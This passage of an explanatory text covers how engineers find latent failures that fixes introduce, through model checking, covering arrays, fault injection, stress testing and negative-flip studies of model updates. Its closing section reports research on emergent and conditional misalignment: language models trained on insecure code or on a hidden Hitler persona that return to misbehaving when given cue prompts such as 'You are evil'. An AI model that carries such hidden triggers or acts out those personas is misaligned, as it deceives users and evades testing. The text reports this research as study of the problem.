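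But the trace doesn't reach the pedestrian. The software that recognises people doesn't use the timer, so the record doesn't link them. They are connected only through the street, because the timer lets the vehicle travel further without a picture and somebody may be in that stretch of road. Similarly, engineers could not have traced the rental company's anti-theft device to a ferry by following wires and data. They could add surroundings to the record, such as "people near the vehicle" or "movement of the ground", but only if they thought of them first.

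Engineers working on a large system can't follow every link, because if each part affects five others, three steps can reach 155 parts (5 + 25 + 125). They will probably stop where the effect seems too small to matter, but they may be judging that by how the system behaves under ordinary conditions. Retraining a learned system makes the tracing even harder, because it can change the system's response to almost any input, leaving no small changed part to start from.

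Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the US guidance on changes to certified aircraft and found no process in the relevant rule for managing changes to onboard equipment. They want a safety risk assessment for any change, however small, followed by monitoring for unintended effects. The monitoring would include collecting data from products that have never had a hazard report, as the delivery company could have done with its recordings.

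They also stress the value of recording why designers made each choice. Without those reasons, working out whether a change affects safety is usually very expensive and may be impossible. Engineers often have to repeat an analysis because whoever did it first did not record it or file it where others could find it. If the original specification had said that the vehicle stops without a picture because somebody may be in the road, the trace from the timer would have led to the pedestrian.

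### Model checking with injected faults

Engineers can do part of the search with a model checker, a program that works out whether a model of the system can ever break a stated requirement. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that first extends the model so that faults can occur in it. Engineers model the system's normal behaviour, then choose faults from a library, such as an output that sticks at one value or changes at random. Each fault can be permanent or intermittent.

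A program can find the cut sets by searching for a sequence of events that breaks the requirement. It removes any faults that were not necessary to break the requirement, records the remaining group and excludes every larger group that contains it. It repeats the search until no such sequence remains, at which point the list is complete for that model.

For the delivery vehicle, engineers would have to include the timer in the model and treat both a person in the road and the loss of the vehicle's picture as faults. The program would then report {P, L} even if nobody suspected the timer.

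An ordinary AND gate ignores the order and timing of events, which mattered on Flight 72. xSAP can specify that one event must come before another. Engineers can also use it to draw graphs that give the minimum and maximum time for one failure to lead to the next, and to check whether a graph covers everything the model can do. They can enter common causes, such as debris from a burst engine that damages several parts at once. xSAP treats all other faults as independent when it calculates probabilities, so for the delivery vehicle, someone would have to enter low sun as a common cause.

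### The wheel-brake study

Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, tried this approach on a published example. AIR6110, a document from the engineering body SAE, follows the design of an imaginary airliner's brakes through four versions. The first has one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. In the second, the designers add a backup circuit and a second control unit for safety. In the third, they replace the two control units with one two-channel unit to save money and simplify maintenance.

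The backup circuit includes an accumulator, a store of pressure for use if the pump fails. In the second and third versions, the accumulator sits downstream of the valve that selects a circuit, so a fault in it can contribute to braking that nobody ordered. The designers move it upstream in the fourth version.

AIR6110 reports the problem only for the third version, but the model checker found it in the second. The first version had no selector valve, so the change meant to make braking more dependable introduced the problem. To isolate the effect, the researchers modelled an extra version that kept the second version's control units but moved the accumulator. For the safety requirements they studied, moving it removed no single-fault causes but did remove some combinations of two or more faults, including pairs that could make one wheel brake unexpectedly. As with the delivery timer, engineers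 would therefore have had to consider two events together to see the whole danger of the misplaced accumulator.

The second and third versions gave identical fault trees, which suggests that the cheaper control unit did not reduce safety. But the model left out the parts' locations and so, as with the delivery vehicle, missed a possible link through the surroundings. Two channels in one unit share a location, and the researchers note that this could, very rarely, make both fail together. They left that question for later work.

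The researchers ran 3,150 fault-tree searches, and 61 did not finish within the ten-hour limit. The table gives the number of minimal cut sets of each size for four unwanted events in the final version.

| Unwanted event | One fault | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wheel braking lost | 0 | 6 | 627 | 629 | Not finished |
| Braking lost on the left side | 2 | 2 | 203 | 46,287 | Not finished |
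| All wheels brake unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8,729 |
| One particular wheel brakes unexpectedly | 9 | 12 | 2,596 | 0 | 0 |

The model allowed 261 faults, which can form 33,930 pairs and about 9.7 billion groups of five. Only the search for the single wheel finished when group size was unlimited. For all wheels braking unexpectedly, an analyst who stopped at groups of four faults would find three cut sets and miss 8,729.

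In the surveys of software failures, fewer failures occurred as the number of conditions required rose. The large cut sets in this table don't contradict that, because engineers add backups to prevent small groups of faults from causing an accident, which leaves the larger groups. Larger groups are also less likely to occur if the faults are independent, so the single pair that can make all the wheels brake probably accounts for nearly all of that event's calculated probability of 2.5 in 100 billion. A common cause could make some of the larger groups much more likely.

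The researchers also tried a faster method based on contracts, in which each part guarantees certain behaviour if its inputs meet stated assumptions. This method produced fault trees for all the system-level requirements in a few minutes. However, it overestimates the cut sets, and determining by how much is still an open problem.

Contracts could also help engineers check fixes. If the contract for the delivery vehicle's software had included a guarantee that the vehicle would brake whenever the picture was missing, adding the timer would have violated it, and the next automatic check would have reported the violation. But the makers would have had to write that guarantee first, and they had never recorded that the needless stops protected anyone.

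The evidence for model checking has the same weakness as some of the evidence for STPA. Several of the researchers had built xSAP, and their institute, FBK, says Boeing funded the joint project. Wilkinson and colleagues later used the same tools on a similar brake example. They considered it a relatively simple aircraft function and said more work was needed to find out how well the method works on larger systems.

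Building the model was useful in itself, because specialists had to supply important information that AIR6110 left out as background knowledge. But the researchers also had to simplify the model. They limited pressure to whole numbers from 0 to 10, let the accumulator supply pressure forever and made every part except the wheels respond instantly. Instant responses in a model of the delivery vehicle would remove the one-second delay, so the program would not find {P, L}.

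## Finding latent interactions by testing and simulation

A test on the real delivery vehicle includes the timer's one-second delay even if nobody modeled it. But the hazard appears only if the vehicle loses its picture just as a dummy pedestrian steps out, and testers who don't suspect the timer have no particular reason to arrange that. They can choose tests that systematically combine many conditions, or have a program search a simulation for harmful combinations.

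### Covering arrays

Ten conditions that can each be on or off form 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Testing them all on a track at ten tests a day would take over three months. But each test sets all ten conditions, so it checks one on/off combination for each of the 45 pairs, and a few well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations for every pair.

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any t conditions appears at least once. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011) report in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* that the smallest arrays for ten on/off conditions have 6 tests for covering every pair, 12 for every group of three and 24 for every group of four. The table shows a six-test array built by a method they describe, with the conditions labelled A to J.

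| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every condition is off in test 1 and on in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two conditions are both off in test 1. They are also on together at least once, because two groups of three cannot fit into five tests without overlapping. And since the groups differ, each condition is on in some test where the other is off.

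Let A be a 0.8-second loss of the picture and B a person stepping out 3.5 metres ahead at that moment. The other eight conditions might include rain, a heavy load and a slope. Tests 2 and 3 contain both A and B, so the vehicle with the timer hits the dummy in both. Testers did not need to suspect the timer to choose those tests.

The number of tests grows slowly as conditions are added. The same method covers every pair among 100 conditions with 10 tests, and among 1,000 conditions with 14. In general, n tests are enough for up to C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) conditions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

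Covering larger groups of conditions takes many more tests. According to NIST, the number of tests needed to cover every group of t conditions is roughly proportional to v^t log n, where n is the total number of conditions and v is the number of possible values for each. With 20 conditions of five values each, NIST's software needed 444 tests to cover every group of three and 3,019 to cover every group of four. Going from 20 conditions to 30 increased the number for groups of four by only 24 per cent, to 3,749.

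Mathematicians know the smallest possible array in only a few cases, and *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) shows that they are still searching for others. NIST describes the sizes of its published arrays as upper limits. Its example array for testing every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off conditions has 13 tests, one more than necessary. Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some arrays in NIST's library are substantially larger than the best known. The extra tests matter little if a computer runs them, but more if each one takes a crew half a day.

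NIST also tried covering arrays on a module of TCAS, the system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 faulty versions of the module, most with a single small mistake such as ">" in place of ">=". The module's 12 inputs allow 460,800 combinations, and NIST used about 17,000 tests to cover every combination of values for up to six inputs. Tests covering pairs of inputs found 53 per cent of the faults, and tests covering groups of up to five found them all.

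Nearly half of these faults needed more than two conditions, a much larger share than in the medical-device recalls. But people had planted them, so they may not resemble the faults that fixes leave behind. The researchers also had to write a formal specification before a program could work out the correct result of each test. Generating and running all 17,000 tests then took a few minutes.

### What a covering array can miss

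A set of tests that covers every pair can still miss the delivery vehicle's fault. If C is a low battery that slows the vehicle to 1 metre per second, then tests 2 and 3, the only ones with both a lost picture and a pedestrian, also have a low battery. At that speed the vehicle travels at most a metre before the timer runs out, and stops well short of the dummy. All six tests pass. The collision requires a lost picture, a pedestrian and a battery that is not low, and only an array that covers every group of three conditions is certain to include that combination.

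Testers also have to list the conditions before they can combine them. If the rental company's list did not include "on a ferry", the company could have tested every combination of six listed conditions without discovering that ferries set off its anti-theft devices.

Distances and durations can take any value, so testers have to choose a few representative ones. NIST recommends at most eight to ten per condition. The next table shows how this choice can hide the timer's fault. It assumes that the person steps out just as the picture disappears. The old vehicle would have stopped within 2.5 metres in every case.

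| Picture lost for | New vehicle stops after | Person 2.6 m ahead | Person 3.5 m ahead | Person 8 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3 m | Hit | Safe | Safe |
| 0.9 seconds | 7 m | Hit | Hit | Safe |
| 2 seconds | 7.5 m | Hit | Hit | Safe |

A team that always places the dummy 8 metres ahead will never see a collision, however long the picture is gone. Many testers use boundary value analysis, where they test values at each important limit and just on either side of it. The stopping distance of 2.5 metres is such a limit, so they would try 2.6 metres and find the fault. On Flight 72, the important limit was the end of the 1.2-second hold, and a tester would have had to know about the hold to choose a value near that limit.

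An ordinary covering array doesn't specify when each condition begins. If the picture disappears and returns before the dummy moves, the test includes both conditions, but the vehicle brakes normally. NIST describes sequence-covering arrays, which are sets of tests that together put any t events in every possible order. For pairs, two tests are enough, one with all the events in any order and one with that order reversed. Ten events have over 3.6 million possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three.

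NIST reports that testers used this method on a system whose operators connected five devices to a laptop by hand. Its eight steps had about 7,000 valid and distinct orders, so the testers adapted a ready-made set of 12 orders. The method finds faults that depend on the order of events, but the AT&T fault depended on the time between two messages. Testers could have included "less than a hundredth of a second apart" as a condition, but only if they suspected that the timing mattered.

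Even when a test brings the right conditions together, someone has to recognise the failure. A crash is obvious, but a vehicle that brakes a second late and still stops in time appears to have passed. One remedy is to add assertions to the program, which are statements that must always be true and that the computer checks as it runs. A smart card study cited by NIST found 80 to 90 per cent of errors by combining assertions with covering arrays. For the delivery vehicle, the guarantee suggested earlier for the software's contract could serve as an assertion, so that even a lost picture on an empty street would trigger a warning. The engineers might delete the assertion to make the timer work, but they would at least have to think about why it was there.

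### Fault injection

Testers can cut the camera's signal themselves rather than wait for the camera to fail. Deliberately causing a fault during a test is called fault injection. It means one of the rare conditions no longer has to occur by chance, but testers still have to choose which fault to inject, when, and for how long.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain why a single injected error may reveal little. If a driving system misses an obstacle in one camera image, it can brake slightly harder afterwards. If it keeps missing the obstacle as it approaches, harder braking will eventually not be enough. They therefore work backwards from a dangerous vehicle movement to the patterns of errors over time that could cause it. A pattern might specify the total time the system misses an obstacle, in one stretch or several.

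For the delivery vehicle, a person who appears x metres ahead is in danger if the picture is missing for more than (x − 2.5)/5 seconds. At 5 metres, that is half a second. Beyond 7.5 metres, no single loss endangers the person, because the timer runs out and the vehicle stops in time. Testers can use this calculation to decide how long to cut the signal at each distance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also use such patterns of loss to set limits on how often a component may produce them, and they intend the results as evidence for a safety case.

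Injecting faults at random works poorly if only a few places and moments matter. Suppose just one bit in a million in a flight computer's memory can move the elevators when it flips, and only during one hundredth of each second. A random flip then does harm once in 100 million tries. If Daniels's guess about the fault in the A320's L104 software is correct, testers would have been much more likely to find it by concentrating on values that no other channel checked.

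### Feature interaction

Software engineers have studied a similar problem in telephone networks, called feature interaction. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) defines a feature as extra functionality added to the core of a program. Different developers usually add features at different times and test them separately. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes the behaviour of another.

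Suppose Alice has a service that blocks calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is on the phone, the network has to either connect her to Carol or ignore Bob's forwarding. Both services work as specified, and testing either one alone reveals no conflict. The conflict occurs only if the block and the forwarding are both active and Alice calls Bob while he is busy.

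The delivery timer is also a feature in this sense, added to software that already braked for pedestrians. The *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* stresses that some feature interactions are useful, and that whether one is useful or harmful is often a matter of opinion. A latent interaction is always a failure, so the two terms only partly overlap.

Telephone engineers had far too many combinations to examine closely, so many of the methods that Calder and colleagues reviewed began with a quick filter that discarded unlikely combinations before a slower analysis of the rest. This is sensible when customers mainly complain about common conflicts, but a filter based on how often combinations occur would discard latent interactions first. Calder and colleagues also found too little published evidence to say how well the software engineering methods worked.

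Once testers find a failure, they need to know which settings caused it. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature cause as a set of feature choices that meets two requirements. Every valid version of the system with those choices must show the effect, and if any one choice is dropped from the set, at least one version with the remaining choices must not show it.

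A feature cause resembles a minimal cut set, but it can include features that are switched off. In the low-battery example, the cause is a lost picture, a pedestrian and a battery that is not low. To compute such causes exactly, analysts need to know whether each valid version shows the effect, and each added feature can double the number of versions.

### Searching for interactions in driver assistance

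In search-based testing, a program runs some tests, measures how close each came to a failure, and changes the most promising ones to try again, so the values don't all have to be fixed in advance. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, applied this method to two versions of a driving system from the company IEE.

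The system had four features. One followed the car ahead, one obeyed traffic signs, and the other two braked for pedestrians and for other obstacles. Their commands could conflict. For example, the car-following feature might speed up because the car ahead had crossed a junction, while the traffic-sign feature braked for a light about to turn red. Another component then decided which command to follow. Engineers at IEE had already written rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about, using a different strategy in each version.

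Each simulated test had a car ahead, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. The search could change the objects' starting positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction and the level of fog. It scored each test on whether the test reached untried branches of the decision component, how close the car being tested came to breaking a safety requirement, and how close one feature came to dangerously overriding another.

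On average the search found 5.9 unwanted interactions in one version and 7.2 in the other. The engineers confirmed that these were real faults they had not known about. For comparison, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran searches guided only by branches or only by closeness to failure. The search guided by the combined score found more than twice as many interactions as either.

The branch baseline did worse because a program can run every branch without running the dangerous combination. The failure baseline probably did worse because closeness to an accident doesn't always help a search. It would help with the delivery vehicle. With a person 3.5 metres ahead, the vehicle stops 1 metre short if the picture stays on and half a metre short if it disappears for 0.1 seconds. The search can follow this shrinking gap until the vehicle hits the person. At AT&T, messages one second apart and messages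 a fiftieth of a second apart would both have seemed harmless, so there would have been no similar change to guide the search.

The experiment tested one company's early-stage system in a simulator. It shows that experienced engineers can miss interactions among only four features, but not how often those interactions would occur on the road. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues later studied how to repair such failures automatically in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020). Each repair could itself create new interactions, so developers would need to repeat the search afterwards.

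### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely path to a failure. A search that ignores likelihood may return absurd failures, such as a collision that requires five separate instruments to break within a second. Researchers used the method on ACAS X, the system designed to replace TCAS. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

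The simulator's models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots all behave partly at random. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. The algorithm controls the simulation by choosing the seeds at each step, so it can replay a promising encounter exactly up to some moment and then continue it differently. The algorithm doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings.

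The algorithm receives a higher score for more likely events. The score for each step is the logarithm of its probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In base 10, a path to a collision that takes three events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. A path that takes one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −4. The algorithm therefore ranks the first path higher, since it is ten times as likely even though it involves more events.

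According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the searches found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, and the researchers reported them to its developers. They also ran a differential version of the search, which looks for encounters that end badly with a new system but not with the old one. Comparing ACAS X with TCAS this way increased their confidence that ACAS X would be considerably safer. Their results became part of the certification case, and RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted the system.

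A differential search suits latent interactions especially well. An ordinary search on the delivery vehicle might keep finding cases where someone steps out one metre ahead and neither version could avoid them. A differential search would exclude these and look for cases where only the new version hits someone. Developers can compare an AI agent before and after an update in a similar way, as the controlled experiments on learned systems show.

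However, the total risk can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. Suppose the most likely path to a collision has a probability of 1 in a million, and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. Together, those other paths have a probability of 1 in 1,000. A search that finds no failure also doesn't show that none exists, because it may have covered the wrong part of the simulation.

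### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total risk by making rare conditions common in the simulation. To correct for this, testers weight each failure by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Recall that the delivery vehicle loses its picture for a dangerous length of time in 1 hour in 1,000, and that a person steps out at the critical moment in 1 in 10,000 of those cases. Suppose testers simulate one hour at a time and raise both probabilities to one half. The vehicle then hits somebody in about a quarter of the runs, or 100 times in 400. Each collision has a weight of:

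(1/1,000 ÷ 1/2) × (1/10,000 ÷ 1/2) = 0.002 × 0.0002 = 4 in 10 million

Adding up the weights of 100 collisions and dividing by 400 runs gives 1 in 10 million, the correct rate, with a standard error of about 9 per cent. Without importance sampling, testers would need about 1.3 billion simulated hours for the same precision, so the method is over three million times faster here.

That speed-up depends on making the right conditions common. If the testers had raised only the probability of a pedestrian, a collision would have occurred in 1 run in 2,000. They would have had an 82 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in 400 runs and estimating the risk as zero. Testers may not know which conditions matter in a real system, so researchers use algorithms that learn this from earlier runs.

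In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly and colleagues reported that their rare-event simulation method evaluated a simulated vehicle on a highway 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues claimed a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They trained the surrounding simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations, using only the critical moments of each drive.

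Ordinary simulation needs about ten times as many runs when a failure is ten times rarer, so the same method can have a much larger speed-up on a safer vehicle. The later method's larger speed-up therefore doesn't show that it is thousands of times better. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same vehicle, with the same failure rate and required precision. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argued that learning remains difficult because dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them.

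### Whether the simulator contains the coincidence

None of these methods can find the delivery vehicle's fault in a simulator where the camera never loses its picture. Some driving simulators skip the camera and give the software a list of nearby objects, so the loss would never occur. Others might include losses but have no parked van for a person to step out from behind. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX had a similar gap, since they reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the faulty sensor and its alarms.

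Ben Abdessalem and colleagues included fog because it affected the system's ability to detect objects more than any other weather in their simulator. They left out rain and snow and used only one pedestrian, partly because experts advised keeping the simulations simple. These choices are reasonable for finding conflicts between four features, but no search of that simulator could find a conflict that occurs only when two pedestrians cross from opposite sides.

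The simulator also has to reproduce the correlations between real-world conditions. In the importance-sampling example, the testers treated losses and pedestrians as independent. If low sun makes them correlated, the simulation's estimate will still be about 1 in 10 million, and more runs will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The delivery company could check for this by comparing the simulator with its old recordings. If the recordings show people in the road after a lost picture far more often than the simulator does, the simulator is missing a connection between the two. The engineers could find this error without knowing its cause.

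## Controlled experiments on changes to learned systems

The delivery company can test its old and new vehicles on the same simulated street and attribute any difference to the timer, because the rest of the software is identical. A developer who retrains a learned system can't limit the change to one part in this way, because training adjusts a very large number of internal values together.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers change the values that one input tends to take, the model may give different weight to all its other inputs. Adding or removing an input, or choosing different training data, can have the same effect.

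Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on what an image shows, and each is wrong about a different 10 images in every 100. The vote is then always right. Developers retrain the first model until it is wrong about only 5 images, but the second model is wrong about the same 5, so the vote is now wrong about those 5. Sculley and colleagues also warn about correcting a signal that another model has learned from. If the delivery vehicle's distance readings were always 10 per cent too short, a braking model trained on them would learn to brake at a reading of 9 metres, when a person was 10 metres away. Once somebody corrects the readings, the vehicle brakes a metre closer to the person.

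Experimenters have an advantage with learned systems because they can keep a copy of the old model and give both versions the same input. To show a latent interaction, they need to run both versions with and without the suspected condition and find that only the new version fails, and only when the condition is present.

### Negative flips

The simplest comparison ignores conditions and counts negative flips, which are inputs that the old model handled correctly and the updated model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers:

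negative flip rate = (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all test inputs)

Two copies of one model differed only in the random values from which training began. Each classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent. If each copy was right on half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of the test images and leave the accuracy unchanged. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate successor introduced errors on about 3 per cent of the images (the negative flip rate).

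Two models with the same error rate share many of their errors, much as Knight and Leveson's student programs did. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, both models were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The negative flip rate was 6.4 per cent, but it would have been about 21 per cent (0.70 × 0.30) if their errors had been independent.

Developers can lower the rate by penalising the new model during training when its output differs from the old model's, with a larger penalty on images the old model got right. This method, called focal distillation, cut the rate from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent and raised the new model's overall error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models cut the rate further, to 1.7 per cent, but needed about 16 times as many parameters. Focal distillation can preserve the old behaviour only in situations that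 the training examples include. If the delivery company's recordings contained no one stepping out during a lost picture, the penalty would not train the new model to keep stopping when that happens.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) says that negative flips are most likely when an update adds categories. For instance, if the delivery company teaches its vehicle to recognise scooter riders as a separate category, the new model may start to label some pedestrians as scooter riders.

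### Updates to language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips, which are problems that the old model got right and the new model got wrong, in five updates to small open language models released between December 2023 and April 2025. They used two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives negative flips as a percentage of the old model's correct answers.

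| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen 3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly, but it correctly answered about 428 that Qwen 2.5 had missed.

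These percentages are higher than Yan and colleagues' partly because Sheng and Lu divide by the old model's correct answers instead of by all the questions. By Yan's formula, the 29.3 per cent in the first row would be 12.2 per cent. Guessing also inflates the figures for hard multiple-choice tests. A model that picks at random among four options will, on average, lose 75 per cent of its correct answers when rerun, even though its ability hasn't changed. GPQA has four options and the models scored close to chance on it, so its high rates are weak evidence of lost ability. The mathematics results are harder to explain this way, because a model rarely guesses a numerical answer correctly.

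Sheng and Lu examined whether flips could be predicted. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence was a fairly good predictor. Given one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the old model had been less confident about the flipped one 74 to 84 per cent of the time. On HumanEval the figure was 44 to 64 per cent, which is close to chance. *ELODI* (2022), an earlier study of image classifiers, likewise notes that negative flips include confident mistakes as well as borderline cases.

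They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this repaired 29 per cent of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. But that was only five programming problems, and they had chosen the warning signal after seeing the results. In another example, it repaired 27 per cent of the flips but still lowered accuracy slightly, because the old model got other questions wrong.

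Similar losses occur in applied work. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to 3 lost 22.6 per cent of previously correct judgements, and moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent. Reverting from Llama 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's correct judgements, so a company that relied on the new version could not safely undo the update. *RAGFlip* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison when developers replace only the search component of a system that looks up documents before answering.

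Nearly all of these flips are ordinary regressions, because the new model fails on a test question with no rare condition present. The result closest to an interaction comes from the relevance study, where updates to nearly all the model families lost many more correct judgements with one set of instructions than with another. But neither set was rare, and updates caused losses with both.

A list of flips could still help the delivery company find a latent interaction. If most flips came from images with both low sun and a pushchair, and few from images with only one of these, the engineers would have found a joint condition. They would first have to label the conditions in each image, and the test set would have to include the combination.

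### Training a model to ignore small changes

Image classifiers can make absurd mistakes when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Developers defend against this by training the model to give the same answer for every image within some small distance of a training image. This fix relies on an assumption similar to the one behind the delivery timer, that a small change doesn't matter.

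That assumption fails when a small change alters what the image shows. Suppose developers train the vehicle's model to ignore any change affecting up to 100 pixels, and a child far down the street fills 40. A model that meets this requirement must give the same answer for the picture of the empty street and the picture with the child, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on images with small changes that altered the correct label, according to human judges. Models trained to resist small changes often kept their old answer, including some with a mathematical proof of their resistance. The proofs were correct, but they guaranteed the same answer in cases where it should have changed. The defences reduced accuracy on such images. Tramèr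 and colleagues trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the right answer and are more stable than they should be, so a model can rely on them and ignore a detail that matters.

The result has the pattern of a latent interaction, because the defended model does well on ordinary images but worse than an undefended one on these unusual ones. The researchers made the unusual images on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they occur by chance. The undefended model remains open to the original attack, so a developer who has read the paper and still chooses the defence is making a known trade-off.

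*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", which occur when developers replace a model that withstood a small alteration to an image with one that doesn't. If both models classify the unaltered image correctly, rerunning the old test on that image won't reveal the flip. Only the combination of the new model and the alteration fails, and this pattern identifies a latent interaction. Because an attacker could make the alteration common, the usual estimate of how rarely it occurs would offer no protection.

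### Inoculation prompting

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and it then produced praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters to developers because they may have failed to remove bad examples from their training data.

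*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a simple remedy for bad behaviour learned in training. Developers add an instruction that explains the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", during training and leave it out when people use the model. This probably works because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training does less to make the model bad in general. Models trained this way very rarely showed the unwanted behaviour by default.

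But the models trained on insecure code had still learned the bad behaviour. The same paper reports that the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and that "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

### Whether the trait returns under similar cues

In a much larger test, reported in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated eight copies of GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then gave them other instructions. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough to produce misaligned answers, but it had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code. These comparisons show that only the combination of the training and the cue caused the failure.

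A second experiment used a small set of questions that asked for answers in an unusual format, and whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when a question asked for that format, and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name in at most 1 per cent of answers when the instruction was absent, and in nearly all answers when it was restored.

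Similar instructions, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!", also worked on some of the models, producing the name in up to 90 per cent of one model's answers and none of another's. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also worked on some models. A developer checking a list of possible instructions for dangerous ones would probably approve both.

Before inoculation, the unusual format alone was enough to bring out the persona in the trained model. Afterwards, the failure usually required both the format and a suitable instruction. Unlike Boeing's change to MCAS, which removed a condition, inoculation raised the interaction order, making the failure rarer but harder to find by testing.

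Whether this counts as a latent interaction depends on which change is considered the fix. If the fix is the whole round of training, it counts, because the original model was safe with and without the cue. If the fix is only the added instruction, the right comparison is a model trained on the same bad data without inoculation, which already misbehaved. In that case, inoculation would have hidden most of an existing fault. In the Hitler experiment it may also have done some harm, since the rate of nearly 100 per cent is far above the original 31. Dubiński and colleagues also tried the same instructions on the models trained without inoculation, and some instructions raised the rate while others lowered it.

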